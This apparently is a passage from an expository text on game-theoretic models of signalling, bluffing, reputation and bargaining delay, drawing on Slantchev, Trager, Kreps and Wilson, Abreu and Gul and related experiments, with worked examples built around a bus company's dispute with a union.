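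In Slantchev's model, one state holds a territory and another may challenge for it. The holder does not know how much the challenger values the territory, and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. In one numerical case, the challenger would lose a lot by fighting, so the holder keeps only a small force. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.33 do not challenge. All the others mobilise just enough to make the holder give it up. Those above 0.42 would fight if the holder resisted, and those between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing.

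When the holder sees the challenger mobilise, he raises his estimate of the chance that the challenger would fight from 58 to 87 per cent, and he concedes. He has learned only that the challenger is not among the third who would have stayed at home. He still cannot tell fighters from bluffers any better, since both are certain to mobilise and do so in the same numbers, so the odds between them remain 58 to 9. The holder could have driven the bluffers out with a force about four times as large, but it would have cost him more than it was worth.

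In Slantchev's other case, the challenger loses little by fighting. The holder then keeps a much larger force, and nobody bluffs. Challengers who place a middling value on what is at stake mobilise a moderate force and go to war. Those who value it most mobilise a larger force, and the holder gives in without a fight. An observer who took a larger mobilisation as a sign of greater danger of war would therefore be wrong in this case.

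Spending can also create a commitment. Slantchev describes a holder who would rather give up the territory than fight for it. Giving it up is worth 0 to him, and the best war he could plan for is worth −0.02. Suppose he spends 0.37 on troops anyway. Giving up would now leave him at −0.37, while fighting would leave him no worse than −0.05, so he will fight. If the challenger's own value for the territory is 0.5 and both sides know it, she does not challenge him. An observer who saw only the troops might wrongly infer that he was already resolved to fight before he bought them.

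### When words are enough

*Cheap talk* is talk that carries no direct penalty for the speaker and does not bind him. Between opponents it usually tells the listener little, because if some sentence reliably won concessions, every agent would say it. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, shows that a demand can be an exception, because making a large one may mean giving up a smaller one that the other side would probably have granted.

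Suppose the company and the union could compromise by moving new drivers to the full scale after two years. The union values abolition of the lower scale at 1, the compromise at 0.6 and no change at 0. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the company would abolish the lower scale to avoid a strike, a 50 per cent chance that it would agree only to the compromise, and a 30 per cent chance that it would concede nothing. If the union demands abolition, a company that will not abolish the lower scale makes no offer, because it expects a strike whether or not it makes one.

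A union that would never strike can expect 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from demanding abolition and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 from asking for the compromise, so it asks for the compromise. So does a union that would strike over no change but not over the compromise, if it sees the odds in the same way. Only a union that would strike even over the compromise demands abolition, so the company can believe that demand. Asking for less reveals some weakness, since the company now thinks it more likely that the union would put up with no change. The union accepts this because the compromise is its best chance of getting anything.

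Trager gives two conditions for this to work. First, the larger demand must be less likely to succeed even when the other side believes it. If there were a 60 per cent chance that the company would abolish the scale and a 20 per cent chance that it would go only as far as the compromise, demanding abolition would be worth 0.6 and demanding the compromise 0.48. Every union would then demand abolition, and the demand would convey no information. Second, both sides must share in the gains from avoiding a fight. If any union that admitted it would compromise were pushed down to the least it would accept, it would have nothing to lose by overstating its case. This is why words convey nothing in a standard model where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

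Trager's examples come from diplomacy. In 1859 Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm, and rejected a compromise under which Austria would have pulled its own troops back from the border in return. Lord Loftus, the British ambassador, concluded in private that the Austrians would never agree to it. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait in 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, too few for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. Washington gave up a withdrawal that Iraq was much more likely to carry out, and this only made sense if Washington cared a great deal about the equipment. Trager shows what Iraq could have inferred, which may not be what it did infer. He also grants that Loftus probably had other reasons for his conclusion.

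Adding a second issue can also help. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), who show that cheap talk can convey information about several issues together even when it could convey none about a single issue. A union that says it cares more about pay scales than about holiday rotas is also admitting that it cares less about rotas, which a union with the opposite priorities would not want to say. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* discusses a German position that reached Russia privately and in noncommittal terms. German leaders had no domestic audience to answer to and incurred no explicit cost, so neither of Fearon's mechanisms can explain what Russia learned.

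### Strong agents that send no signal

If a costly act is evidence of commitment, its absence must be evidence against commitment. In the one-day strike example that evidence is conclusive, because every committed union strikes. But this depends on the payoffs. Another union might expect to come out ahead by 0.2 in an all-out strike. Giving a day's warning is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.15 to it, while going straight to the all-out strike is worth 0.2, so the union with the least to fear from an all-out strike gives no warning.

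An agent may also want its opponent to think it weak. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* begins with the autumn of 1950, when American and allied forces under the United Nations were deciding whether to advance through North Korea. China had threatened to intervene, but Washington saw none of the preparations it expected from a country that meant to fight. Beijing was not ready for air raids, and there seemed to be no general mobilisation. In late November, American commanders still estimated that China had no more than 70,000 men in Korea, when it had over 300,000. The troops hid during the day, and their officers had orders to shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft passed over. The allied offensive that began on 24 November ran into them and collapsed.

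Schelling found China's secrecy hard to explain, since a conspicuous early entry might have stopped the advance without a battle. Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state in a crisis wants to appear strong to get a better settlement, but also wants to appear weak so that its opponent will be unprepared if there is a war. China also had reason to fear that American aircraft would destroy any force it revealed.

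In Slantchev's model, a strong state sometimes hides its strength by making the modest demand that a weak state would make. Suppose that arming costs the opponent 0.2 and lowers the state's chance of winning by 0.1 if it is weak and by 0.4 if it is strong. The opponent then benefits from arming only if the probability of facing a strong state is above one third. If 50 states in a hundred are strong, 25 of them pretend to be weak under Slantchev's formula. The opponent sees 75 modest demands, exactly a third of them from strong states, and does not arm. If only 40 were strong, 30 of them would pretend, so strong states hide their strength more often when the opponent thinks strength is less likely.

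The model shows that hiding can be rational, but Chinese leaders may not have reasoned this way. Their secrecy would look the same if they had already given up on deterrence and simply wanted to win.

### Mistaken agents that pay in good faith

One common explanation for war, which Fearon lists in *Rationalist explanations for war*, is that leaders neglect its costs or misunderstand how their actions will bring it about. Leaders who make these mistakes will also send costly signals and mean what they signal.

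Suppose the union wrongly believes that the company cannot survive a long stoppage. It thinks a one-day strike has an 80 per cent chance of ending the dispute, and that if the company holds firm, an all-out strike would be worth 0.2 to the union. On these beliefs, the one-day strike is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.59, so the union strikes, and it carries on striking if the company holds firm, just as a committed union would.

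Making a strike more costly would not reliably separate committed unions from mistaken ones, and might deter the committed ones instead. A committed union will accept a cost of up to 1.5 for certain victory. A mistaken union's limit depends on what it thinks it will gain, so it may be higher or lower, and a cost it has failed to notice will not deter it at all. Spence makes the general point in a footnote that the cost of a signal can vary with one ability and not with another, so a signal useful for some jobs is useless for others. A strike can show that a union is willing to bear the cost of striking without showing whether its reasons are sound.

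Mistaken unions also make it easier for strategic unions to bluff. Suppose the starting probabilities are again 0.3 for committed, 0.5 for strategic and 0.2 for mistaken, and that an all-out strike by a mistaken union would hurt the company as much as one by a committed union. Half of all unions would now carry out the threat, up from 30 per cent, so strategic unions can bluff with probability 2/3 instead of 2/7 before the company's probability of an all-out strike falls to 0.6. The manager then learns exactly as much from the one-day strike as she did from a refusal in the earlier three-way example, and her probability that the union is mistaken is again 0.24.

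## Weighing a record of firm acts

Suppose the manager finds ten earlier refusals in her files, spread over fifteen years, and no case in which the union gave way. Leaving mistakes aside again, each refusal multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten would raise her probability that the union is committed from 0.3 to 0.96. But this calculation assumes that a strategic union always refuses with probability 0.6. A union with decades of bargaining ahead has much more reason to look firm than one that will soon merge and never negotiate again, so even many early refusals may provide almost no evidence of commitment.

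### The chain-store game

The standard model of such a record comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1978 described a retail chain with a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he does, the chain either shares the market with him or fights a price war that costs them both money. Each rival sees everything that happened in the earlier towns.

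Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, write the payoffs in each town as follows, where *a* is more than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1:

| What happens | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | a |
| The rival enters and the chain shares | b | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

If there were only one town, the chain would share, because 0 is better than −1, so the rival would enter. Selten showed that with twenty towns every rival still enters and the chain never fights, provided everyone knows the chain's payoffs, even though fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share whatever it has done before. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore can't deter the last rival, and the chain shares there too. The same reasoning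 applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by having the chain's rivals think there is a small chance that it does better by fighting than by sharing, perhaps because of its costs or because its owner enjoys a fight. Such a chain is committed, whereas an ordinary chain, with the payoffs in the table, fights only for strategic reasons. In a companion article in the same journal issue, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the idea in models closer to real industries.

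### What each fight is worth as evidence

Let *b* be 0.5, and suppose the rivals start with a probability of 0.1 that the chain is committed. Let *n* be the number of towns left, counting the present one, and *p* the rivals' current probability of commitment. A committed chain always fights. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an ordinary chain shares in the last town. Before that it is certain to fight if *p* is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise it fights with probability

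(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) × p / ((1 − p) × bⁿ⁻¹)

This is the rate at which a fight raises the rivals' probability to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. The next rival stays out if *p* is above bⁿ, enters if *p* is below bⁿ, and is indifferent if they are equal.

| Towns left | Probability of commitment before entry | Chance that an ordinary chain fights | Probability of commitment after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
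| 4 | 0.1 | 7/9 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

With five towns left, both kinds of chain would fight any rival who entered. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the rivals would learn nothing from a fight. The same is true with fifty towns left.

If a hundred chains each face a new rival with three towns left, all 10 committed chains fight and so do 30 of the 90 ordinary ones, so a chain that fights is committed with probability 10/40, or 0.25. If another rival then enters, the 10 committed chains fight again, along with 10 of the 30 ordinary ones that fought the first time, so a chain that fights both times is committed with probability 0.5. In the last town, only the 10 committed chains fight.

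Near the end, ordinary chains fight only some of the time, for the same reason that only some strategic unions staged the one-day strike. A fight would persuade everybody if ordinary chains never fought, and nobody if they always did.

The rivals work all this out in advance. A rival who entered with four towns left would meet a fight with probability 0.8 and lose 0.3 on average, so he stays out. With three left, the probability of a fight is only 0.4 and he gains 0.1 on average, so he enters. If there are twenty towns, the first seventeen rivals stay out and the chain never has to fight them. Their probability that the chain is committed stays at 0.1, but they stay out because they know that an ordinary chain would fight too. Kreps and Wilson note that even rivals who started with a probability of one in a thousand would stay out while more than ten towns remained.

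A less careful rival might assume that only a committed chain would fight, and so treat the first fight as proof of commitment. If all the rivals thought like this, an ordinary chain with at least two towns left would fight anyone who entered, since a price war costs 1 and each rival it frightens off is worth more than 1. The first fight would then be no evidence of commitment. The first rival would also misjudge his prospects, putting the chance of a fight at 0.1 and expecting to gain 0.4 by entering when he was certain to lose 0.5.

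A chain that fights because it wrongly thinks price wars are profitable would at first have the same record as a committed one. But over a long record the chain has time to learn, as the observer does. After five price wars it has had five sets of losses, and if it fights a sixth rival, it is harder to believe that it has misjudged the cost. This inference holds only for mistakes that experience would correct, and a chain that expects its rivals to give up soon can keep expecting it after every loss.

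### What a patient agent can secure

Kreps and Wilson point out that rivals can only be surprised a limited number of times. In the example, a rival enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is at most 0.5. If the chain then fights, Bayes' rule at least doubles rivals' probability that it is committed, because a committed chain was certain to fight. Three such fights would raise that probability from 0.1 to at least 0.8, and nobody enters when it is that high. A chain that fights everyone who enters therefore fights at most three times, however many towns there are.

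Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised this result in 1989 and 1992. As Pei (2020) summarises it in *Trust and Betrayals*, a patient enough agent can secure almost the payoff it would get if it could publicly bind itself to the fixed way of behaving that served it best. This holds in every equilibrium, as long as observers give some probability, however small, to a type that always behaves that way.

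Patience helps the chain. Suppose the series of towns never ends, *a* is 2, and the chain values a payoff in the next town at 0.99 of the same payoff in this one. If it could bind itself to fight, no rival would enter and it would get 2 in every town. If it can't bind itself but always fights anyway, it faces at worst three price wars in the first three towns, which lower its weighted average payoff to 1.91. A less patient chain, with a value of 0.9 instead of 0.99, might average only 1.19 in the same case.

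Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee requires that observers can work out how the agent has acted from what they see. It can fail if observers can avoid testing the agent. In Pei's example, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. If no one buys, no one finds out whether the seller would have cheated, so even a patient seller who deserves trust may never get any. A chain store doesn't have this problem, because it wants its rivals to stay away.

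The guarantee also depends on only one side having a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson find that when the same rival keeps coming back, and he and the chain are unsure of each other's payoffs, the two play a game of chicken in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first.

### Why false reputations fade

In the chain-store game everyone can see exactly what the chain did, but in many real disputes observers see only a result that also depends on luck. Witkowski (2012), in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, discusses online sellers, who may send the goods as promised but have the parcel get lost in the post. For cases like this, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that a false reputation does not last. Witkowski explains that an ordinary seller cheats occasionally, which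 in the long run almost surely reveals that he is ordinary.

An ordinary seller, who is not committed to honest dealing, cheats because a good reputation makes it safe. If buyers are nearly sure that he is committed, they will blame a missing parcel on the post and keep buying. But evidence against him builds up as more parcels go missing. If 5 per cent of a committed seller's parcels go missing and 10 per cent of an ordinary seller's, 2 missing parcels in 20 shift the odds towards the seller being ordinary by a factor of only 1.5, while 20 in 200 shift them by a factor of 62. When buyers can see every act, a single lapse exposes the seller, so he may never risk one and his false reputation can survive.

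This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's proof that a patient agent can be sure of nearly everything a committed one would get, because the agent's reputation can collapse so late that the loss hardly matters to it. Suppose an ordinary seller makes 2 on every sale until buyers see through him and nothing afterwards, and values each sale at 0.99 of the one before. If they see through him after 400 sales, his weighted average is still 1.96. A more patient seller, who values each sale at 0.999 of the one before, would average only 0.66 if they caught him at the same point. Since Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee gets better as patience increases, the more patient seller must take longer to give himself away. Fudenberg and Levine ask how much an agent can earn as it becomes more patient, while Cripps and colleagues take its patience as given and ask what observers will eventually believe.

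A spotless record can be less informative to the manager when the union's acts were easy to observe. If the press reported all ten refusals on the day, a strategic union would have been careful not to concede. But if the union also made hundreds of small depot agreements that outsiders learned about only through their results, a strategic union would have conceded in some of them. If she finds no more concessions in those agreements than chance would explain, that is good evidence of commitment.

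### When observers see only part of the record

Most observers never see the full record. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, studies a market in which each buyer can see whether each earlier buyer trusted the seller, but can see what the seller did only in the last few sales. Pei shows that the seller can do as badly as if he had no reputation to build, no matter how patient he is or how many recent sales each buyer sees, as long as that number is limited.

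In Pei's example, a seller loses 1 when he provides high quality to a buyer who doesn't trust him, and gets 2 per sale once buyers trust him. Each buyer sees only the seller's latest act. If it was high quality, the buyer trusts him with some small probability, and once one buyer has trusted him, later buyers do too. A seller who values each sale at 0.9 of the one before will accept the loss of 1 for roughly a one in twenty chance of being trusted from then on. At 0.99, a chance of about one in two hundred is enough. In some equilibria, buyers trust him with only about that probability. The more patient he is, the more slowly buyers learn in these equilibria, and the delay cancels everything he gains from eventually being trusted.

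Showing buyers a longer record, say twenty past sales instead of ten, doesn't solve this problem. Pei finds that inspecting a small fraction of current products and certifying the good ones can help, provided nobody can forge the certificate or attach it to a bad product. Telling buyers only which inspected products are bad does not work. Similarly, seeing that every other bus company has backed down doesn't show the manager what the union did. She would learn more from a single document that only a committed union could have produced.

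Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, consider an agent that has committed to acting in a certain way with some probability, and observers who must estimate that probability from a few acts. The agent's ideal choice is often the lowest probability that would still persuade observers, but this leaves no margin for bad luck. If buyers trust a seller who keeps his word at least half the time, and he does so exactly half the time, a buyer who sees ten sales has a 38 per cent chance of counting fewer than five kept promises. If he keeps his word 70 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 5 per cent. An observer with a short record may therefore be looking at an agent firmer than it would need to be if everyone could see the whole record.

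### Lenders and borrowers in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. A borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and everyone could see how earlier loans had ended. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for one version, in a currency exchangeable for dollars. A lender got 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and got 10 for refusing to lend. An ordinary borrower got 60 for repaying, 150 for defaulting and 10 if there was no loan. Some borrowers had payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Everyone knew the proportion of these borrowers, which was 33 per cent in three of the first six experiments and 10 per cent in the others.

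With these payoffs, a lender should lend if the chance of repayment is above 11/14, or about 79 per cent. For the 33 per cent version, Kreps and Wilson's method predicts that ordinary borrowers will repay the first three loans, repay the fourth with probability 0.8, and default more and more often after that.

After many repetitions, play roughly followed this pattern, but ordinary borrowers repaid for longer and more often than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would make sense if lenders had arrived with a "homemade" belief that 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would behave like the honest ones. In the 33 per cent version, this belief raises the lenders' starting probability from 0.33 to 0.44, and ordinary borrowers should then start defaulting at the fifth loan instead of the fourth. A figure of about 17 per cent also fitted the 10 per cent version and a further set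 of experiments in which no borrower had the honest payoffs.

The estimates all gave the same figure, but Schmidt points out that each relied on a single round, the first in which many borrowers defaulted. When he fitted several versions of the theory to all the rounds, some fitted well, but the size of the adjustment they needed varied between experimental designs.

Neral and Ochs ran a similar experiment in 1992, and then reduced what borrowers gained by defaulting. In theory, lenders late in the game should lend just often enough to keep an ordinary borrower undecided between repaying and defaulting, so they should lend less often when defaulting is less tempting. Borrowers should default as often as before, because how often they default depends on the lenders' payoffs. Schmidt reports that both predictions failed, and that no homemade belief could reconcile them with the results. He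 also describes an experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin on the chain-store game itself. Even when the experimenters included no committed chains, players built reputations instead of following Selten's reasoning back to the first town. But they too departed from the equilibrium in ways that homemade beliefs would not explain.

People in these experiments seem to protect a reputation while it is useful and exploit it towards the end. An observer can therefore reasonably give more weight to a firm act that comes late, when the agent has little left to gain from a reputation. The exact probabilities in the theory are much less reliable.

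### Where the committed type comes from

All of this depends on an assumed type. Without it, Selten's argument applies and the chain never fights. Kreps and Wilson admit that their choice of type was ad hoc. They suspect that choosing the right small uncertainty could produce almost any behaviour in such a model, and they add that "nothing in the theory of games will help one" make that choice.

They also argue that the assumption is weaker than it looks. Selten's reasoning requires every rival to know that the chain is ordinary, to know that all the others know it, and so on without end. Milgrom pointed out to them that a small doubt anywhere in this series can be enough to break the reasoning. Even if every rival knows that the chain is ordinary, each may fear that the chain will fight him to impress others who might not know. Some such doubt nearly always exists in real life, and the homemade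 beliefs are some evidence that people bring it even to a laboratory.

Other theorists have tried to explain why an agent would act like a committed type. Pei cites Weinstein and Yildiz, who show that some fixed patterns of behaviour can come from agents maximising their own payoffs, and Caruana and Einav, who derive commitment from the difficulty of changing course. The second explanation fits the union, whose officers would need a conference vote to reverse their policy.

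Pei's *Trust and Betrayals* has no committed types. Every seller in the model gains by cheating a buyer who trusts him, and sellers differ only in their cost of honest work. Suppose a trusted seller gets 1 by cheating, or 1 minus this cost by being honest, and a buyer trusts him if the chance of honesty is at least half. If buyers knew that a patient seller's cost was 0.5, he could average no more than 0.5. If they think it might be as low as 0.2, he can average up to 0.67. A seller can therefore benefit from a reputation for being less tempted than he is, even when everyone knows that every seller is tempted.

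In the equilibria that are best for the seller, even the least tempted seller does not follow a fixed rule. Sellers with intermediate costs are all honest about half the time in the long run, so a buyer who only counted honest sales could not tell them apart. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, a seller who cheats loses some reputation but can earn it back.

This affects how the manager should read a single concession among the ten refusals. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a committed agent never retreats, so one retreat proves that the agent was never committed. But if even the firmest union she can realistically imagine would sometimes concede, one concession should make her think it less likely that she is facing such a union, without ruling it out.

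## Weighing delay in a bargaining standoff

Each week of a standoff gives the manager new behaviour to interpret. Suppose the dispute over pay scales is over, and the company and the union must now divide the savings from a new timetable. Each demands 60 per cent, the drivers have stopped work, and neither side has moved for five weeks. A committed union would still be holding out, but so would a strategic one that expected the company to give in first. To learn anything from the delay, the manager has to know how quickly strategic unions give up, which depends partly on whether they expect her to give in.

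### A war of attrition

Game theorists call this kind of contest a *war of attrition*. Both sides lose by waiting, and whoever gives in first gets less. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) presents a standard model in which either side might be *obstinate*. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share, accepts any offer at least that good and rejects everything else. An ordinary bargainer is strategic and makes the same demand only in the hope that the other side will yield. Neither side knows which kind it is facing. The obstinate bargainer matches a commitment type in Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook, where only one side might be of that type.

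Abreu and Gul prove that ordinary bargainers gain nothing by offering a compromise if both sides can make offers often enough, whatever the order of the offers. An obstinate bargainer never compromises, so anyone who offers to must be ordinary. Once a bargainer has revealed this, and the other side may still be obstinate, they do best to give in immediately. An ordinary bargainer therefore chooses at each moment between waiting and accepting the other side's whole demand.

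Consider the company's choice. If it concedes now, it keeps 0.4 of the savings. If the union concedes, the company gets 0.6, which is 0.2 more. This 0.2 is the amount in dispute, the excess of the two demands over the sum available. Let the discount rate be 0.1 a week for both sides, so that a settlement loses about a tenth of its value with each week of delay. Waiting then costs the company about 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a week. If the union concedes at a rate of λ a week, waiting gains the company about λ × 0.2. The two are equal when

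λ = (0.1 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.2

The general rule is that each side concedes at a rate equal to

(the other side's discount rate × what the other side gets by conceding) / the amount in dispute

Unions must concede at a rate that leaves an ordinary company indifferent between giving in and waiting. If they conceded more slowly, the company would give in at once, and no union would concede when it was about to win. If they conceded faster, the company would wait, and an ordinary union would have no reason to hold out.

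The rate of 0.2 applies to all the unions still holding out, including the obstinate ones, because the manager can't tell them apart. About 37 per cent of them will still be holding out five weeks later. Since obstinate unions never concede, all the concessions come from ordinary ones, and the rate at which each remaining ordinary union concedes rises as their numbers fall.

### How quickly the manager should change her mind

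Suppose the union starts with a probability of 0.10 that the company is obstinate, and the manager starts with a probability of 0.05 that the union is. At a rate of 0.2, the union would become certain about the company after 11.5 weeks, and the manager would become certain about the union after 15. But the two have to become certain at the same moment. If the union became certain first, an ordinary union would give in then. An ordinary company would expect this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, which would violate the constant rate of concession the model requires.

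The union closes the gap by conceding at the very start with probability 0.5. Out of a hundred unions, 50 give in at once. The other 50 include all five obstinate ones, so the manager's probability rises to 0.10, the same as the union's probability that the company is obstinate. From then on both rise together. If the company holds firm throughout, the hundred unions look like this:

| Time | Unions still holding out | Obstinate unions among them | Manager's probability that the union is obstinate |
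|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone can concede | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Just after the start | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 5 weeks | 18 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 10 weeks | 7 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 11.5 weeks | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Delay is evidence of obstinacy, but fairly weak evidence for a long time. After five weeks, the union is still almost three times as likely to be ordinary as obstinate. If ordinary unions never imitated obstinate ones, they would all give in on the first day, and any union still holding out on the second would have to be obstinate. Because ordinary unions do imitate obstinate ones, it takes nearly three months to reach that conclusion.

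Delay also reduces what both sides can expect to gain. In this example an ordinary union can expect 0.4 of the savings and an ordinary company 0.5, so a tenth is lost. If each side had started with a 0.10 probability of being obstinate, each could expect only 0.4. Abreu and Gul point out that nearly all of this loss comes from waiting, since with those starting probabilities only one pair in a hundred would be two obstinate bargainers who never agree.

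### When the same delay means less

How much the manager learns in five weeks depends on how far apart the sides are. If each had demanded 80 per cent, the amount in dispute would be 0.6 and conceding would bring only 0.2, so the concession rate would fall to about 0.033. Her probability would then rise from 0.10 just after the start to only 0.12 after five weeks, and she would need 69 weeks to be certain. Each side has a lot to win and little to lose by waiting, so even ordinary bargainers wait a long time.

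The manager also learns more from the union's refusal to end the strike if her own company is more impatient. If the company's discount rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the union would have to concede at a rate of 0.4 to keep the company waiting. The company would be the weaker side, and would give in at the start with probability 0.55. If it held out, the manager's probability that the union was obstinate would rise from 0.05 to 0.37 over five weeks of refusal.

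A larger demand makes a bargainer's delay weaker evidence that it is obstinate. Suppose a company and a union each have a 0.10 initial probability of being obstinate, and the company demands 0.7 while the union demands 0.6. The union would get only 0.3 by conceding, so it loses little by waiting, and the company needs to concede at a rate of only 0.1 to keep it holding out. The union concedes at a rate of 0.133. Because the company concedes more slowly, its reputation for obstinacy also grows more slowly while it holds out. To catch up, it has to concede at the start with probability 0.44. If it had demanded 0.6, it would not have had to concede at the start.

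When several demands are possible, the one a union chooses is also evidence of whether it is obstinate. Suppose one union in ten is obstinate, and half of the obstinate ones demand 0.6. If 80 per cent of ordinary unions copy that demand, a union that makes it is obstinate with probability 0.065. If only 20 per cent copy it, the probability is 0.22. A demand that everyone expects an obstinate union to make is therefore poor evidence of obstinacy, and a standoff over it starts with a lower probability that the union is obstinate.

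These results depend on obstinate bargainers being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with an example in which the obstinate type demands a fixed share but accepts anything above 80 per cent of it. An obstinate union that demanded 0.6 of the savings would then accept just over 0.48. An ordinary union would reject that offer if it could expect about half once both sides stopped pretending to be obstinate, so a refusal would prove that the union was not obstinate. A manager who doubts that anyone is completely rigid might therefore learn more from one well-chosen offer than from waiting another month.

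She might also think the union is simply patient, perhaps because its strike fund is large. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* covers bargaining in which one side does not know which of two discount rates the other has. If obstinate types never waver from their opening demands, the talks almost always end nearly at once, and the uninformed side gets about what it would get if it knew its opponent was the more patient type. In that model, doubt about the union's patience costs the manager money but does not produce a long strike.

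### Waiting on a false forecast

A union that overrates its prospects will also wait. Suppose it thinks the company will concede at a rate of 0.5 a week, when the true rate is 0.2. It expects waiting to gain it 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 a week and cost it 0.04, so it is sure that it should wait. An ordinary union with accurate beliefs would be indifferent between waiting and conceding.

Suppose that five unions in a hundred are obstinate, five are mistaken in this way and 90 are ordinary, and that the mistaken ones don't revise their forecast. The company then faces ten unions in a hundred that will never give in. If the company also starts at 0.10, neither side concedes at the start. After five weeks 37 unions are still holding out, and the manager's probability is 0.14 for obstinate and 0.14 for mistaken. After 11.5 weeks only ten are holding out. She is now certain that the union will not give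 in as things stand, but she still can't tell whether it is committed or mistaken. An ordinary company will have conceded by this point, even though opening its books might have ended the strike.

In practice a mistaken union may learn from the wait, as a chain store can from its price wars. If companies conceded at a rate of 0.5 a week, only 8 per cent would hold out for five weeks, so a union that expected this rate should doubt it by then. But if a union believes the company's bank will call in its loans in October, the company's silence in July gives it no reason to doubt that belief.

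### Standoffs in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, tested Abreu and Gul's model experimentally. Players first announced demands. If the demands were incompatible, each player could then wait or concede. The experimenters introduced some obstinate types, who stuck to their demands, so that ordinary participants had somebody to imitate.

Embrey and colleagues found that people imitated obstinate players, as the theory predicts. But they also found people whose opening demands already gave the obstinate players what they wanted. If obstinate players always claimed 60 per cent, for example, such a person would ask for 40. These people never enter a standoff with an obstinate player, so an observer who studies only standoffs will miss some of the most accommodating bargainers.

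The participants also made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their conflicts lasted longer, so the model's timetable is risky to use. If unions in the bus dispute conceded at half the predicted rate, five weeks of delay would raise the manager's probability from 0.10 to 0.16 instead of 0.27. But the conflicts may have lasted longer because some participants were obstinate without any prompting from the experimenters, in which case she should have started above 0.10. She cannot tell from the length of the conflicts alone which correction she needs.

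*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) favours the second reading and cites evidence from eBay's Best Offer platform, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement and many end without a deal. In Abreu and Gul's model, ordinary bargainers settle almost at once when obstinacy is very rare and they can choose from a wide range of demands. Within that model, frequent delay therefore suggests that people think obstinacy is fairly common, though delay on eBay could also come from buyers and sellers who misjudge what an item is worth.

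Delay also depends on who is bargaining. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues ran another experiment based on Abreu and Gul's model. When players did not know each other's gender, men were more likely than women to imitate the obstinate types, but the difference disappeared when they did know. Pairs of men also delayed longer than other pairs. So the manager cannot assume that all ordinary bargainers give in at the same rate, or that one person would give in at the same rate against every opponent.

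### Several standoffs at once

Suppose the company is in dispute with both its drivers and its mechanics, and everyone can see any concession. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser study a central player, here the company, that bargains with two outsiders who do not bargain with each other. The central player is either obstinate in both disputes or ordinary in both. If the company gives in to one union, it shows that it is ordinary and then gives in to the other straight away.

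All the demands are again 0.6 and all the discount rates 0.1, and the two disputes are equally valuable. The starting probabilities of obstinacy are 0.20 for the drivers, 0.10 for the company and 0.05 for the mechanics. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's equilibrium, the drivers do not concede for the first three and a half weeks. They are waiting for the mechanics to give in, because the company would then be the weaker side against the drivers and might concede to them at once. Ordinary drivers would certainly hold out during these weeks too, so the delay is no evidence of obstinacy, and the manager's probability that the drivers are obstinate stays at 0.20.

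The mechanics' silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence of obstinacy than it would be in separate talks. While the drivers wait, the company can gain from holding out only if the mechanics concede, but holding out delays both settlements. The mechanics therefore have to concede at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.2 to keep the company from giving in. Over the three and a half weeks, the manager's probability that the mechanics are obstinate rises from 0.05 to 0.20, while the unions' probability that the company is obstinate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. All three parties are then equally likely to be obstinate, and each concedes at a rate of 0.2 until about 11.5 weeks. A manager who applied the two-party timetable to both unions would give too much weight to the drivers' patience as evidence of obstinacy and too little to the mechanics'.

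An ordinary company could expect a total of 0.9 from the two disputes if the talks were separate, but only 0.8 if they are linked. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser prove that the central player, here the company, never gains from having a single reputation in both disputes. The single reputation changes anyone's payoff only if one of the outsiders, here the unions, is more likely to be obstinate than either of the other two players. If the drivers' dispute were worth three times as much as the mechanics', the company would give in to both unions at the start with probability 0.29, even though it was initially more likely than the mechanics to be obstinate. An observer who knew only about the mechanics' dispute would find this concession hard to explain.

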